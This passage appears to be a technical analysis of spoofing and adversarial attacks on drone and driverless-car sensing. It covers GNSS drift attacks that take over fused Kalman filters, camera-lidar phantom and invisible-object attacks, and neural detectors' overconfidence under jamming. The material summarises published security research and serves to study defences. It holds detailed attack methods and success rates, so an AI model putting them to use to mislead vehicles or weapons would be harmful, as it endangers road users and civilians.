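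Small alterations are more useful against target recognition than against navigation. Euromaidan Press reports that Russian troops paint zebra-like stripes on vehicles to confuse vision models. A vehicle 7 metres long covers about 0.05 percent of the 4-hectare frame, so neither its paint nor a decoy beside it would noticeably affect the drone's position estimate.

The defender of a fixed site is better placed, because he knows where an attacking drone has to end up. Smoke over the surroundings could prevent the drone's last precise matches without imitating anything. He can also buy satellite images like those stored in the drone and use them to find places that are easy to confuse, though they would not show him the drone's route or its network. Tampering with the stored map before launch would be cheaper than altering the ground, but it would mean attacking the opponent's supply chain and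 computers, and Malone and colleagues expect operators to make the map read-only.

### Checking the satellite position against the ground

Map matching can also expose a false satellite fix. If the camera places the drone over a particular road junction and the satellite receiver reports a position 300 metres away, one of them is wrong. The comparison also reveals a slow drift that passes the filter's consistency test, because the false signal does not affect the camera match. If matches are accurate to 20 metres and the alarm is set at three times that distance, a false position drifting at 1 metre a second would trigger it after about a minute. Perun says its drones recognise a counterfeit signal and switch to optical navigation automatically, but it has published no detection or false-alarm rate.

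Checking a position fix against a map match works only if the software does not use that fix to choose where to search. Suppose a spoofer has moved a drone's reported position by 3 kilometres, and the software looks for a match within 500 metres of it. The best match will be at most 500 metres from the false position and will seem to support it. Only the poor quality of the match would reveal the attack. Searching around an estimate from inertial navigation and odometry avoids this problem if the spoofed fixes have not already corrupted that estimate.

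The software also needs a rule for which position to reject when the satellite fix and the image match disagree. A wrong match over repetitive ground could make it discard a genuine satellite fix, so a careful design would require several matches that agree with the drone's motion before the software rejects satellite data.

### Magnetic maps, stars and other substitutes

The Belfer Center study also reviews other ways to find position without GPS, including magnetic navigation. Rocks in the Earth's crust make the magnetic field slightly stronger or weaker from place to place, and an aircraft can match its readings to a map of these variations. The method works in cloud and at night, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory have demonstrated it on aircraft. A sufficiently detailed global map is not yet publicly available. Falsifying the field from the ground would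 be difficult, since the field of a magnet or coil weakens with roughly the cube of the distance. The magnetometer on the Geran-4 does a simpler job, and the Ukrainian statement mentions no magnetic map.

Star trackers are mature on spacecraft, but small ones that work in daylight are only now appearing. Receivers can also use mobile-phone, television or Iridium satellite signals, but an enemy can jam these, and they may disappear if war destroys the transmitters. Companies such as Xona and TrustPoint propose navigation satellites in low orbit, which would be exposed to anti-satellite weapons, as GPS satellites are. Inertial sensors based on cold atoms could drift far less, but according to the study they are probably five to ten years from regular use on small platforms.

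Each navigation source fails in different conditions, so the study proposes a system that uses the best one available and switches to the next when that one fails. According to the study, Russia and China have not fielded an integrated system of this kind. The Geran-5 K5-K, which appeared after the study, combines satellite, inertial and image-based navigation, but no public information shows how its software chooses between them.

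The study illustrates the cascade with a browser simulation called loc8. Its median errors of about 6 metres for visual matching, 28 for terrain and 95 for magnetic are design targets, not measurements. In one run under full cloud, a simulated drone flew 25 kilometres across Pratas Atoll in the South China Sea with 44 checkpoints. Visual matching gave no fixes, terrain matching gave 31 and magnetic matching gave 10, and the drone had to rely on inertial navigation at the other three. The study presents this as the cascade working as designed, but a real altimeter would probably have supplied far fewer than 31 fixes, because an atoll is low, flat and surrounded by water, and by the study's own account terrain matching does poorly over flat ground. The drone would then have depended much more on a magnetic map that does not yet exist in the necessary detail.

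## Spoofing systems that combine several sensors

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of position or of the scene, as when a drone compares its satellite position with the ground below. The argument for fusion as a defence is that an attacker has to deceive several physical channels at once, and consistently. A radio transmitter that shifts a drone's satellite position does not affect its camera. To make a system with a camera and a lidar detect a phantom vehicle, an attacker has to change the camera image, inject lidar points in the same direction and at a plausible distance, and keep the two aligned as everything moves.

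Researchers have proposed sensor fusion as a defence against spoofing more often than they have tested it. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception of driverless cars. Sixteen of the studies propose fusion as a defence without evidence that it would stop the attack they describe, and only seven attacked a fused system. The review excludes drones because their sensors and software differ too much from those of cars.

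### How a filter shares out its trust

Suppose GNSS and a lidar that matches its scans to a map each give an independent estimate of the same position, with typical errors (standard deviations) σG and σL. The weighted average with the smallest expected error gives GNSS the weight

w = σL² / (σG² + σL²)

and lidar the rest. The square of a standard deviation is the variance, so the weight on GNSS is the lidar's variance divided by the sum of the two variances. A Kalman filter applies the same rule when it combines a new measurement with its own prediction. The table shows what this means for a false GNSS offset of 1 metre, if the filter accepts it.

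| Reported GNSS error | Reported lidar error | Weight on GNSS | Shift in the combined position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.1 m | 4% | 0.04 m |
| 0.5 m | 1 m | 80% | 0.8 m |
| 0.05 m | 0.1 m | 80% | 0.8 m |

The first two rows have the same false offset, but in the second the lidar is less precise, perhaps because of rain or an outdated map, and the combined position moves 20 times as far. In the third, the lidar works well, but the GNSS receiver reports an error of only 5 centimetres, as it might if the counterfeit signal is strong and clean. The formula gives the best average only if the errors it uses, which the sensors report or engineers assume, are correct.

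### Why a slow drift passes a consistency test

A common version of the consistency test, the chi-squared test, squares the innovation (the gap between the fix and the prediction), divides it by its expected variance and rejects the fix if the result exceeds 3.841. For a single coordinate, this limit is 1.96 standard deviations, which a genuine measurement exceeds one time in 20.

In a hypothetical example, a filter is corrected only by GNSS. Its prediction has an error of 0.25 metres and each fix an error of 0.5 metres, so the gap between them has a standard deviation of 0.56 metres. The filter rejects any fix more than 1.1 metres from its prediction, and otherwise moves its estimate a fifth of the way toward the fix. It therefore rejects a sudden jump of 5 metres. If the attacker instead moves the false position by 0.1 metres per fix, the gap grows to 0.5 metres and stays there, because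 each correction then equals the 0.1 metres that the false position moves. Every fix passes, and the estimate follows about half a metre behind the false position. After 100 fixes, the estimate is more than 9 metres off.

The drift passes because the test examines each fix separately. Genuine innovations scatter on both sides of zero, while those caused by the drift all fall on one side. The average of 20 genuine innovations has a standard deviation of 0.125 metres, so an average of 0.5 metres would stand out. Park and Yoo's monitor, which caught every attacked flight in their ArduPilot simulation, also used these raw differences. But if the attacker drifts five times as slowly, the average is only 0.1 metres. Detecting it with the same confidence takes about 500 fixes, by which time the drone is some 10 metres off course. Innocent errors, such as signals reflected off buildings, can also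 push the innovations to one side for a while.

A second sensor limits the damage by pulling the estimate back between GNSS fixes. If each false fix adds at most m to the deviation, and the other sensor then leaves a fraction r of the total, the deviation cannot grow beyond

m / (1 − r)

Suppose m is 0.2 metres and five lidar readings arrive between fixes. If each reading removes 30 percent of the deviation, r is 0.7⁵, or 0.17, and the deviation stays under 0.24 metres. If the lidar is less certain and each reading removes only 5 percent, r is 0.77 and the limit rises to 0.88 metres. With a deviation that large, the lidar readings may differ so much from the filter's estimate that they fail the consistency test. If the filter discards them, r becomes 1 and the deviation has no limit.

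### How GNSS took over a fused position

Shen, Won and colleagues (*Drift with Devil*, 2020) found this failure in the positioning software of Apollo, the driving system that the Chinese company Baidu was already using in its robotaxis. The software uses a conventional Kalman filter to combine high-grade GNSS once a second, lidar map matching five times a second and inertial measurements 200 times a second, and rejects outliers with a chi-squared test. In Baidu's tests, its positioning error was 5.4 centimetres.

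In one scenario that researchers studied, the attacker drives behind the victim and transmits false GNSS signals. The victim steers to correct the apparent error, so a false shift to the right moves the car to the left. A deviation of about 0.9 metres is enough to take the car off a local road, and 2.4 metres puts it in the oncoming lane.

For each ten-second window of a recorded four-minute drive in California, Shen and colleagues first searched for the false positions that would push the filter's output furthest. In 76 percent of the windows, the deviation stayed below 0.9 metres. On an artificial drive without sensor noise, the largest deviation was 7.6 centimetres. Fusion therefore protected the car most of the time, but in 14 percent of the recorded windows the deviation passed 2 metres. It grew exponentially, and the filter ended up rejecting the lidar as an outlier, which they call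 the take-over effect. In the simple model above, the deviation would grow steadily. The real filter is probably worse because a false fix also disturbs its velocity estimate.

Take-overs occurred mainly when the filter's estimate was uncertain. The odds of a take-over were about 21 times as high when the filter's uncertainty was large at the start of the window, and 12 times as high when the lidar reported a large error. The corresponding correlations were moderate, at 0.42 and 0.44.

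An attacker in another car cannot read the filter's uncertainty, but he can infer it from how the victim drives. In the team's attack, he keeps the false position fixes at a small constant offset and watches the victim. If the victim starts to leave its lane, the filter is giving the false fixes unusual weight, and he quickly enlarges the offset. The table gives results on the California drive for attacks lasting up to two minutes.

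| Attack | Car leaves the road | Car enters the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset, then growing | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Constant offset only | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Growing offset only | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| Random offsets | 3.7% | 0.2% |

Across six recorded drives, the full attack succeeded in at least 97 percent of trials when the gowas to force the vehicle off the road and 91 percent when it was to force it into the oncoming lane, in less than 30 seconds on average. These results use the best settings for each drive, which an attacker would not know beforehand. Settings chosen on other drives succeeded 84 and 81 percent of the time, respectively. The trials started one second apart, so they overlap heavily. Five of the drives lacked the map that the lidar software needs, so the team used the true position in place of the lidar's output. They consider this the hardest case for the attacker,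 but they gave that perfect lidar an ordinary reported error, so the filter gave it no more weight than an average one.

Nobody tried the attack on a real car. In a simulator running Apollo's full software, the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a traffic sign in another. The attacker had to know the victim's position to within centimetres, which a car close behind can measure with its own lidar. An air-defence crew tracking a small drone by radar would have a much rougher estimate of its position.

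The team repeated the attack on an open-source fusion filter that researchers at ETH Zurich had developed for drones, whose ordinary error on the same drive was 1.17 metres. Even random offsets moved its output far enough to put a car off the road in 96 percent of attempts. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the filter's instability and consider the Apollo results more representative of commercial cars. A military drone with cheap sensors may well resemble the ETH filter more than Apollo's. A shift of 0.9 metres hardly matters to a drone in open country, but the attack on Apollo still succeeded more than 91 percent of the time on average when the team raised the required deviation to 10 metres.

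### Defences, and what came after

Shen and colleagues see three ways to reduce the risk. Receivers could detect counterfeit signals, for example by their power or direction of arrival, though skilled spoofers can evade some of these checks. Better lidar positioning would shorten the periods when the filter's estimate is uncertain, but it depends on advances in sensing whose timing is unpredictable. Engineers could most quickly add a check of the filter's output against an independent source, such as a camera that follows the lane markings. At the time, Apollo used lane detection only to calibrate its cameras.

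Even a perfect alarm would leave the car without a trustworthy position, and the car might stop in the middle of a motorway. Using the camera's position to correct the filter would also be sensor fusion, which an attacker could in principle take over in the same way. The team did not solve this problem.

Researchers have since done little work on attacking positioning systems that fuse several sensors. Khan and colleagues list seven fusion attacks, and the only later one on positioning is a 2022 study that extracted a copy of the victim's localisation model. Park and Yoo's work on drone swarms is more similar to the earlier attack, because their attacker hides the drift he causes within the normal drift of the reference that should reveal it.

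### Learned fusion of camera and lidar

Engineers can log the weights a Kalman filter gives to each sensor. In a network that detects objects from camera and lidar together, training sets the balance between the sensors implicitly, across a very large number of parameters, and that balance can differ from one scene to the next. Engineers can measure it only by altering one input and observing the output.

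Designers can combine sensor data at different stages. Early fusion merges the data before detection, for instance by projecting each lidar point into the image and attaching the colour at that pixel. In middle fusion, a separate network turns each sensor's data into features, and a joint network finds objects in the merged features. Late fusion uses a separate detector for each sensor and then matches the resulting boxes, often with hand-written rules. In a cascaded design, the camera detector draws a box and a lidar network processes only the points inside it.

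In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) began by placing false lidar points near the car, ignoring the camera image. This generally succeeded less than 5 percent of the time against three of the four camera-lidar detectors. The fourth, EPNet, was easier to fool, but nearly 40 percent of its detections were false even without an attack.

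The frustum attack works because a single camera measures direction but not distance. The camera's box around a real car could come from an object anywhere in a truncated pyramid, or frustum, that widens with distance. False lidar points anywhere in the frustum are consistent with the image. In one example, 20 false points scattered 7 metres behind a car made the system report a car there and miss the real one, although the real car was only 25 metres away and had returned 238 points.

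The team simulated more than 75 million variations on KITTI, a public set of recorded drives. The attacker does not need the network's parameters, and a random cluster worked about as well as the outline of a car.

| Design | Detectors | False points placed without regard to the camera | False points in line with a real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascaded | Frustum PointNet, Frustum ConvNet | under 5% | nearly every car attackable at 15–40 m |
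| Middle | AVOD | under 5% | nearly every car attackable at 15–40 m |
| Middle | EPNet | often fooled | nearly every car attackable at 15–40 m |
| Late | Apollo | outside this test | misled tracking and control in a simulator |

"Attackable" is a generous measure because it requires only that at least one combination of distance and number of points (up to 200) produced a false detection. A real attacker would have to find that combination in time. The team also demonstrated physically that it could place the points, but with a stationary spoofer and a stationary VLP-16, an old lidar that lacks the random pulse timing that protects newer ones.

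A detector could roughly judge the car's distance from its size in the picture, since a car 32 metres away looks about a fifth smaller than the same car at 25 metres. A check on apparent size, a pair of cameras or a radar could expose the false distance, though cars differ enough in height that size alone would miss small shifts. The attack would often not help against a drone diving at a vehicle, because the false object lies in the same direction as the real one and a drone that steers by direction would still hit the vehicle. It would matter more against a weapon that uses distance to decide when to explode.

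Attackers can also exploit cross-checks to hide real objects. The lidar defence CARLO rejects a detected object if many laser beams appear to pass through it, so Hallyburton and colleagues placed random false points behind real vehicles. CARLO then rejected the vehicles as fakes in more than 40 percent of cases at 50 metres.

### One object that misleads both sensors

Spoofing only the lidar leaves the camera's data intact, so a better fusion method could in principle correct the error. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, removed that possibility by attacking both sensors with a single object. They started with a digital model of an object such as a traffic cone and used software to adjust its shape until both the camera and lidar networks failed to detect it. Changing the shape alters the pixels and the lidar points together, so the attacker does not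 have to synchronise separate attacks on the two sensors.

The attack succeeded more than 91 percent of the time against the fusion software in Apollo and in the open-source system Autoware, in tests on 100 recorded scenes for each of three types of object. A simulated Apollo car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. In a physical test, a lidar on a car failed to detect a 3D-printed object in 107 of 108 frames. The physical test with both sensors used a miniature scene, and the attack succeeded at 85 to 90 percent of 20 positions.

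The attacker needs full knowledge of the fusion software, though objects computed for one algorithm worked on others about 75 percent of the time. A tank crew can't reshape its vehicle as freely as someone with a 3D printer can reshape a cone. Panels or loads on the outside of the tank might have a similar effect, but the study did not test that.

Khan and colleagues instead tested a phantom that appears in both sensors. They pasted a pedestrian into a KITTI image, added a matching cluster of lidar points and ran a detector on the scene. It detected the phantom with a confidence of 0.74, against 0.43 for a real car. This is weak evidence about fusion, because it comes from one edited scene and Hallyburton and colleagues list the detector, PointPillars, as a lidar-only model. If Khan and colleagues used the ordinary version, the image did not affect the result. The premise is still reasonable,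 since a network that receives matching false data from both sensors has no disagreement between them to reveal the fraud. Producing such data is difficult, though. By the review's own estimate, an attacker would have to align the two signals to within 10 to 50 milliseconds, and the infrared filters in car cameras would block much of an invisible laser's light.

### Training with one sensor missing

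To keep a fused network from depending on a single sensor, designers can blank out one sensor's data at random during training, much as researchers delete messages when training drone teams. The network then has to find vehicles with only the camera or only the lidar, which should help when a laser whites out the whole camera image or a lidar fails.

Training with blanked sensors is less useful against spoofing than against sensor loss, because a spoofed sensor still returns data and so is not recognisably empty. The training may even make phantom objects easier to create, since a network that has learned to report a vehicle from one sensor's data may be more likely to accept a vehicle that only one sensor detects. This depends on whether the network learns to distinguish a dead lidar from a working lidar that finds nothing at that spot.

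Training a network to resist false sensor data would require examples in which the sensors contradict each other, such as a car's lidar points combined with a camera image of an empty road, labeled "no car". The training data would also need the reverse case, a real car whose lidar points are missing. The first kind of example teaches the network to reject a car that only one sensor detects, while the second teaches it to accept one, so the designer has to decide whether it is worse to report a false car or miss a real one.

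### When fusion lowers exposure

A late-fusion system can use an "either" rule, which reports an object if at least one sensor detects it, or a "both" rule, which requires all of them to detect it. Suppose an attack on the camera succeeds 30 percent of the time and an independent attack on the lidar succeeds 50 percent of the time.

| Attacker's aim | "Either" rule | "Both" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a real vehicle | 15% | 65% |
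| Create a phantom | 65% | 15% |

Two sensors are therefore worse than the better one alone against some attacks. Requiring two out of three sensors to agree would stop an attack on any single one, but the system would need a third sensor. An object like the printed cone defeats all these rules, because its effects on the sensors are not independent.

In navigation, protection against spoofing depends largely on whether the software compares the sensors before averaging them. If a drone's satellite (GNSS) fix is accurate to 3 metres and its image matching to 20, the drone would give GNSS 98 percent of the weight, so averaging in the image match offers almost no protection. The image match is useful as a separate check, with the software rejecting the satellite fix when the two differ too much. Alternatively, a designer could deliberately overstate the GNSS error so that each source gets half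 the weight. This would halve the effect of a false fix but raise the ordinary error from about 3 metres to 10.

Both methods need the second source to be working. Over cloud, smoke or open sea the drone has no image matches, so the filter grows less certain and gives GNSS more weight when no other sensor can check it. An opponent can wait for such conditions or create them with smoke. Software that doesn't give GNSS more weight merely because the other sensors have dropped out would prevent this, but the drone would then have to fly on inertial navigation, which drifts.

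In target recognition, the rule for combining sensors is partly a legal and moral choice. RAND found that combining kinds of sensor lowers the risk, but this finding covered only attempts to hide objects, and it fits a weapon that accepts a detection from any sensor. A commander who wants to avoid striking civilians would rather require the sensors to agree. An opponent could then hide a tank by defeating whichever sensor is easiest to fool.

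## Why learned models stay confident on jammed input

Even when a rule requires two sensors to agree, software usually uses a confidence threshold to decide what counts as a detection. The threshold keeps out false data only if confidence falls when the data become unreliable. In experiments, confidence usually falls on damaged input, but by less than accuracy does.

### From raw scores to confidence

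A classifier's last layer produces a raw score z for each class, which can be any number. The softmax formula turns the scores into values that add up to 1:

confidence in class k = e^(zₖ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

The confidence depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 2 for "tank" and 1 for "lorry" give "tank" a confidence of 0.73. Scores of −9 and −10 also give 0.73, although they suggest that the image resembles neither. *SmoothOperator* (2026), a paper on recognising unknown classes, writes the output as p(y | x, y ∈ C), the probability of class y given the image x and given that y is one of the known classes C. Because the formula assumes that the image belongs to a known class, the confidence gives no information about whether it does.

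Detectors such as YOLO usually score each class separately against "not this class", which lets them report no objects. But the "not this class" examples also come from the training images, so the score still compares alternatives that occurred in training.

With two classes, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin between the two scores. Suppose the margin grows in proportion to the input. An image with a margin of 1 gives a confidence of 0.73. Multiplying every pixel by 3 raises the confidence to 0.95, and multiplying by 5 raises it to 0.99, although the image contains no new evidence about the object or its surroundings.

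Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that most common networks become highly confident if you scale up almost any input far enough. These networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A network of these units divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. As you scale up the input, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There the margin between two classes grows in proportion to the scale, so the confidence in one class approaches 1.

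The theorem requires that the network be of this piecewise linear type, that no two classes have identical coefficients within a region, and that the input be able to grow without limit. Hein and colleagues consider the second condition very weak. The theorem does not apply directly to ordinary images, because their pixel values have a maximum.

Radar amplitudes vary much more, since a jammer 40 dB above the noise has 100 times the noise's amplitude. However, designers often rescale each sample before it reaches the network, and a jammer adds its signal to the echo instead of scaling the echo. The theorem therefore can't be used to predict what a particular jammed network will do, but it explains why nothing in a standard network's design lowers its confidence far from the training data.

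### Damaging the input step by step

Whether confidence tracks accuracy is a question for experiments. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, applied 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths, to the test images of two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They measured accuracy and expected calibration error, which sorts the predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

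error = Σ (share of predictions in group) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have a confidence of 0.95 and 54 of them are right, while the other 40 have a confidence of 0.6 and 20 are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.07. A network can have a low calibration error without being useful. If it gave every image the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't separate right predictions from wrong ones.

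Ovadia and colleagues found that accuracy and calibration worsened as distortion increased, for every method they tried. Most methods also made highly confident predictions on images that belonged to none of the classes the networks had been trained on.

The type of change to the input also affects confidence. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compares visible damage with unfamiliar variants of a known class, matched so that both reduced the network's accuracy equally. Visible damage lowered average confidence by 17.3 points, but unfamiliar variants lowered it by only 9.9 points. By analogy, noise or dazzling should reduce a target recogniser's confidence more than a clean image of a modified vehicle or a good decoy, even if the recogniser errs equally often on both.

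Calibration also depends on the detector's design. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), YOLO detectors had consistently low calibration error in clear and bad weather, while the transformer-based detector DETR had the largest error.

### Radar, radio and infrared

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests learned radar detectors on real echoes from the sea. A coastal radar at Yantai in China made 71 recordings over three days in 2022, and researchers added echoes from a simulated target. They trained eight detectors, each on one recording, and tested each on the other 70, in which the waves reflected the radar signal differently.

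If a detector's confidence were calibrated, its average confidence would equal its accuracy, so an operator could estimate the error rate without knowing the right answers. The table shows how many percentage points several such estimates were from the true error rate. The table's averages give equal weight to recordings with low and high error rates.

| Method of estimating the error rate | Two classes | Five classes |
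|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Share of outputs below a confidence threshold tuned on familiar data | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Comparison of outputs with the class shares in training | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| The same comparison, counting outputs beyond a tuned cut-off | 2.2 | 6.2 |

Average confidence was least reliable as an estimate of performance for the detectors that made the most errors. It usually made them look much better than they were.

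The comparison in the third row measures how much probability would have to move between classes for the detector's outputs to match the class shares in its training data. If a tenth of the training cells held targets and the detector now confidently reports targets in four tenths, the method estimates an error rate of 30 percent. This works well if the share of real targets stays the same. If the share rose because a fleet arrived and the detector correctly reports it, the estimate is still 30 percent. The results are also for changing waves, not jamming.

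*Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Task Learning for Joint Modulation Recognition and SINR Estimation* (2026) describes a network that estimated signal quality in simulated radio reception and gave a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. The range contained it 90.8 percent of the time under familiar conditions, but only 76.4 percent of the time when signals travelled differently from those in training.

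Speech recognition is a closer parallel to noise jamming, because researchers can add noise at a known strength. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, found that when noise was much stronger than speech, the Whisper model got 10 to 20 percent of word fragments wrong while assigning them a confidence above 0.7.

In *HIT-UAV*, a public set of infrared images from drones, a person occupies about 0.09 percent of the picture. Evaluators usually count a detection as correct if its box's overlap with the true box is at least half of the area that the two cover together. A box of 4 by 12 pixels that is off by two pixels sideways and one vertically scores 0.30 and fails, although it is on the person. In *Correctness Metric Matters*, Zhang and Su (2026) found that, when no other person is nearby, 84 percent of the detections that fail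 this test pass one based on the distance between the boxes.

Researchers trained a detector to match its confidence to the overlap test. This raised its calibration error in images with low, medium and high contrast between people and background (from 0.069 to 0.076 at low contrast), because it lowered the detector's confidence in good detections. Two testers could therefore get different calibration figures for the same scene. Without this training, the error was only slightly higher at low contrast (0.069) than at medium contrast (0.065), so faint targets may do little harm to calibration when the training images include them.

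### A turret scored by its own confidence

Sachdeva, Ganeshkumar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an Adaptive Multispectral Turret System for Autonomous Tracking*, used confidence to measure performance. Their small motorised turret tracked coffee mugs 0.9 metres away with a colour camera and a thermal camera. They blended the two images in 11 proportions, trained a YOLO detector for each blend at each of three light levels, and ranked the 33 detectors by their average confidence and how much it varied between mug colours. The selected detectors had an average confidence of 0.93 in full light, 0.92 in dim light and 0.71 in the dark. A standard YOLO model without this training averaged 0.83, 0.72 and 0.54.

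The average covers only frames in which the detector found something, and the researchers' procedure removes clearly false detections. A detector that finds the mug in 10 frames out of 100 at a confidence of 0.95 would score higher than one that finds it in 95 frames at 0.85. This can distort comparisons, as the researchers' results in the dark show. The standard model's average was low because it scored zero on the blue and black mugs. On the other four mugs, it averaged 0.81 and the selected detector averaged 0.70. Which is better depends on how often each one found the mugs, which average confidence doesn't measure.

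Confidence scores from separately trained models are also not on a common scale. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) cautions that YOLO's scores are not necessarily calibrated. The turret's detectors learned a single class while the standard model learned many, and nobody jammed the turret or dazzled its cameras. For one detector in a fixed scene, a drop in average confidence can still be a simple warning that the input has changed. It cannot be used to estimate the rate of misses or false alarms, and the comparison on sea clutter suggests that it is least reliable when the detector fails most.

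### Recalibration and ensembles

Temperature scaling is a simple remedy for overconfidence. After training, designers divide all scores by a number T, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data. With T = 2, a margin of 5 gives a confidence of 0.92 instead of 0.99. The same T applies to every input, so it does not lower confidence more on a jammed image than on a clean one with the same scores. In Ovadia and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling worked on familiar data and mild distortion, but calibration error increased significantly as distortion grew. In *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, confidence and accuracy diverged when researchers varied the energy of the images, roughly their contrast. Temperature scaling lowered one network's average confidence from 0.98 to 0.75, but the divergence remained.

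Huo and colleagues applied temperature scaling only to the words that a separate component flagged as probably overconfident, which reduced the calibration error in strong noise by 58 percent. That component presumably has to learn from examples, so it could miss overconfident words when the noise is of an unfamiliar kind.

Better calibration doesn't restore lost detections. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a study of foggy street scenes in which recalibration made confidence more accurate, but fog still degraded object detection.

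An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks that start from different random values. If three networks give "tank" a probability of 0.95 and two give "lorry" a probability of 0.95, the average for "tank" is 0.59. Ensembles gave the most reliable confidence in Ovadia and colleagues' tests on distorted photographs, and five networks were enough for most of the gain. *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) reports a similar advantage on weak and unfamiliar radio signals. But five networks need about five times the computation, which is hard to fit on a small drone. Networks with the same design and training data can also make the same mistake, which averaging does not reveal.

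Another option is to build the uncertainty estimate into the network. *Ev-YOLO* (2026) describes a detector whose uncertainty about a box's position responds to added noise. The detector is moderately less accurate than the ordinary version on familiar images.

### Recognising unfamiliar input

Hein and colleagues proposed training a network to give low-confidence answers on noise images. These make up half of each training batch, and the training penalises confident answers on them. A stronger version first searches near each noise image for the variant that gives the highest confidence, then penalises confidence on that variant. Training this way lowered confidence on noise and on photographs from unrelated collections, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same.

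A separate monitor can instead flag input that differs from the training data. Its score does not measure how well the network is performing, as Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) found with simulated and measured radar images in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. A network may be right about an unusual image and wrong about an ordinary one, so the absence of a flag does not prove that the classifier is working. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) points out that monitors that rely on a detector's own bounding boxes may have little to examine under heavy degradation, because the boxes may disappear. A monitor that measures image degradation directly did better.

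Designers can also add a "none of these" class, as some radar networks do for unknown jamming. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) explains the OpenMax method, which computes a network's average internal response to each known class. If the response to a new image is unusually far from the average of the class it resembles most, OpenMax moves part of that class's score to "unknown". The method doesn't help when an unfamiliar object produces a response close to a known class's average.

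*Physically Consistent Risk Calibration for Open-World Alarm Filtering* describes a simulated alarm system that classifies vibrations along an optical fibre and was right 99.9 percent of the time on known types. The system labelled drilling, which was not in its training data, as a vehicle with an average confidence of 0.91, and climbing as walking with 0.98.

The same study tested conformal prediction, which sets a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. To keep false alarms to at most 1 percent of harmless signals, designers run 999 harmless signals through the detector and set the threshold at the 990th smallest score. A new harmless signal is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so its chance of exceeding the threshold is 10 in 1,000. The guarantee needs no assumption about the network, but it holds only if the new signal comes from the same source as the 999. In the simulation,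 the false-alarm rate matched the target for known harmless signals but reached 42 to 64 percent for unknown ones. The researchers' own filter stopped all the unknown ones, but the simulated signals satisfied the assumption the filter relies on.

A system that receives a warning can abstain, which means giving no answer, or pass the case on. *An Uncertainty-Driven Hybrid Deep Learning Approach for Broad-Coverage RF Modulation Recognition* (2026) describes a system that sends uncertain radio signals to a second network. A drone could ask its operator, but jamming may have cut the link. An opponent who only wants to stop an attack gains as much from a drone that abstains as from one that misses.

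### When an opponent chooses the input

Except for training on noise, all of these methods set their thresholds or scales on examples, and their error rates are averages over similar examples. A detector that is right nine times in ten at a confidence of 0.9 may be wrong every time on an image that an opponent keeps presenting. Conformal prediction fails in the same way, because an opponent who finds a signal that scores above the threshold can send it again, and the false-alarm rate for that signal is 100 percent instead of 1 percent.

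Using an ensemble of networks makes it harder for an attacker to find an alteration that fools the system, but doesn't prevent it. The metal reflectors that Lemeire and colleagues optimised against one radar network fooled a second one even more often, so different networks can share weaknesses. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) proposes flagging altered radar images by their high uncertainty, using a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single one. An attacker who knows about this check could search for an alteration that also keeps the uncertainty low.

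One guarantee holds even against a deliberate opponent. Hein and colleagues proved that a different design, the radial basis function network, gives every class nearly equal confidence on any input beyond a certain distance from its training data. But an opponent can stay within that distance, for example by replaying a recording of a real vehicle, the method behind the most effective lidar phantoms. A monitor for unfamiliar input would miss such a false target because it resembles the training data.

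### What a confident error does next

Software that combines detections often treats confidence as a probability. If a dazzled camera reports a tank with confidence 0.99, the odds are 99 to 1 for a tank, and a radar confidence of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4. If the errors are independent and a tank was as likely as not before either reading, multiplying the odds gives about 25 to 1, or a probability of 0.96. If the camera had reported 0.7, the result would be 0.37. Overconfidence gives the camera too much weight in the combined result, much as a navigation filter gives too much weight to a GNSS receiver that understates its error.

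A tracker can make this overconfidence worse by combining detections from successive frames. Three detections at 0.8 combine to 0.98 if their errors are independent. Frames taken under the same jamming probably share their errors, so the second and third add little evidence.

Confidence can also mislead an operator about when to step in. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes a system that decides when to ask a person for help classifying images. It uses a prediction of the person's trust and a confidence estimate from a separate component, because the usual class probabilities do not reliably track accuracy. If that estimate is too high, the system may not ask for help.

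Even without jamming, the reliability of a fixed confidence threshold for engagement depends on how common real targets are. Suppose a detector is calibrated on images in which half the objects are tanks. A confidence of 0.9 then means that the evidence favours a tank by 9 to 1. In an area where only one object in 100 is a tank, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, so a detection at 0.9 is right about 8 percent of the time.

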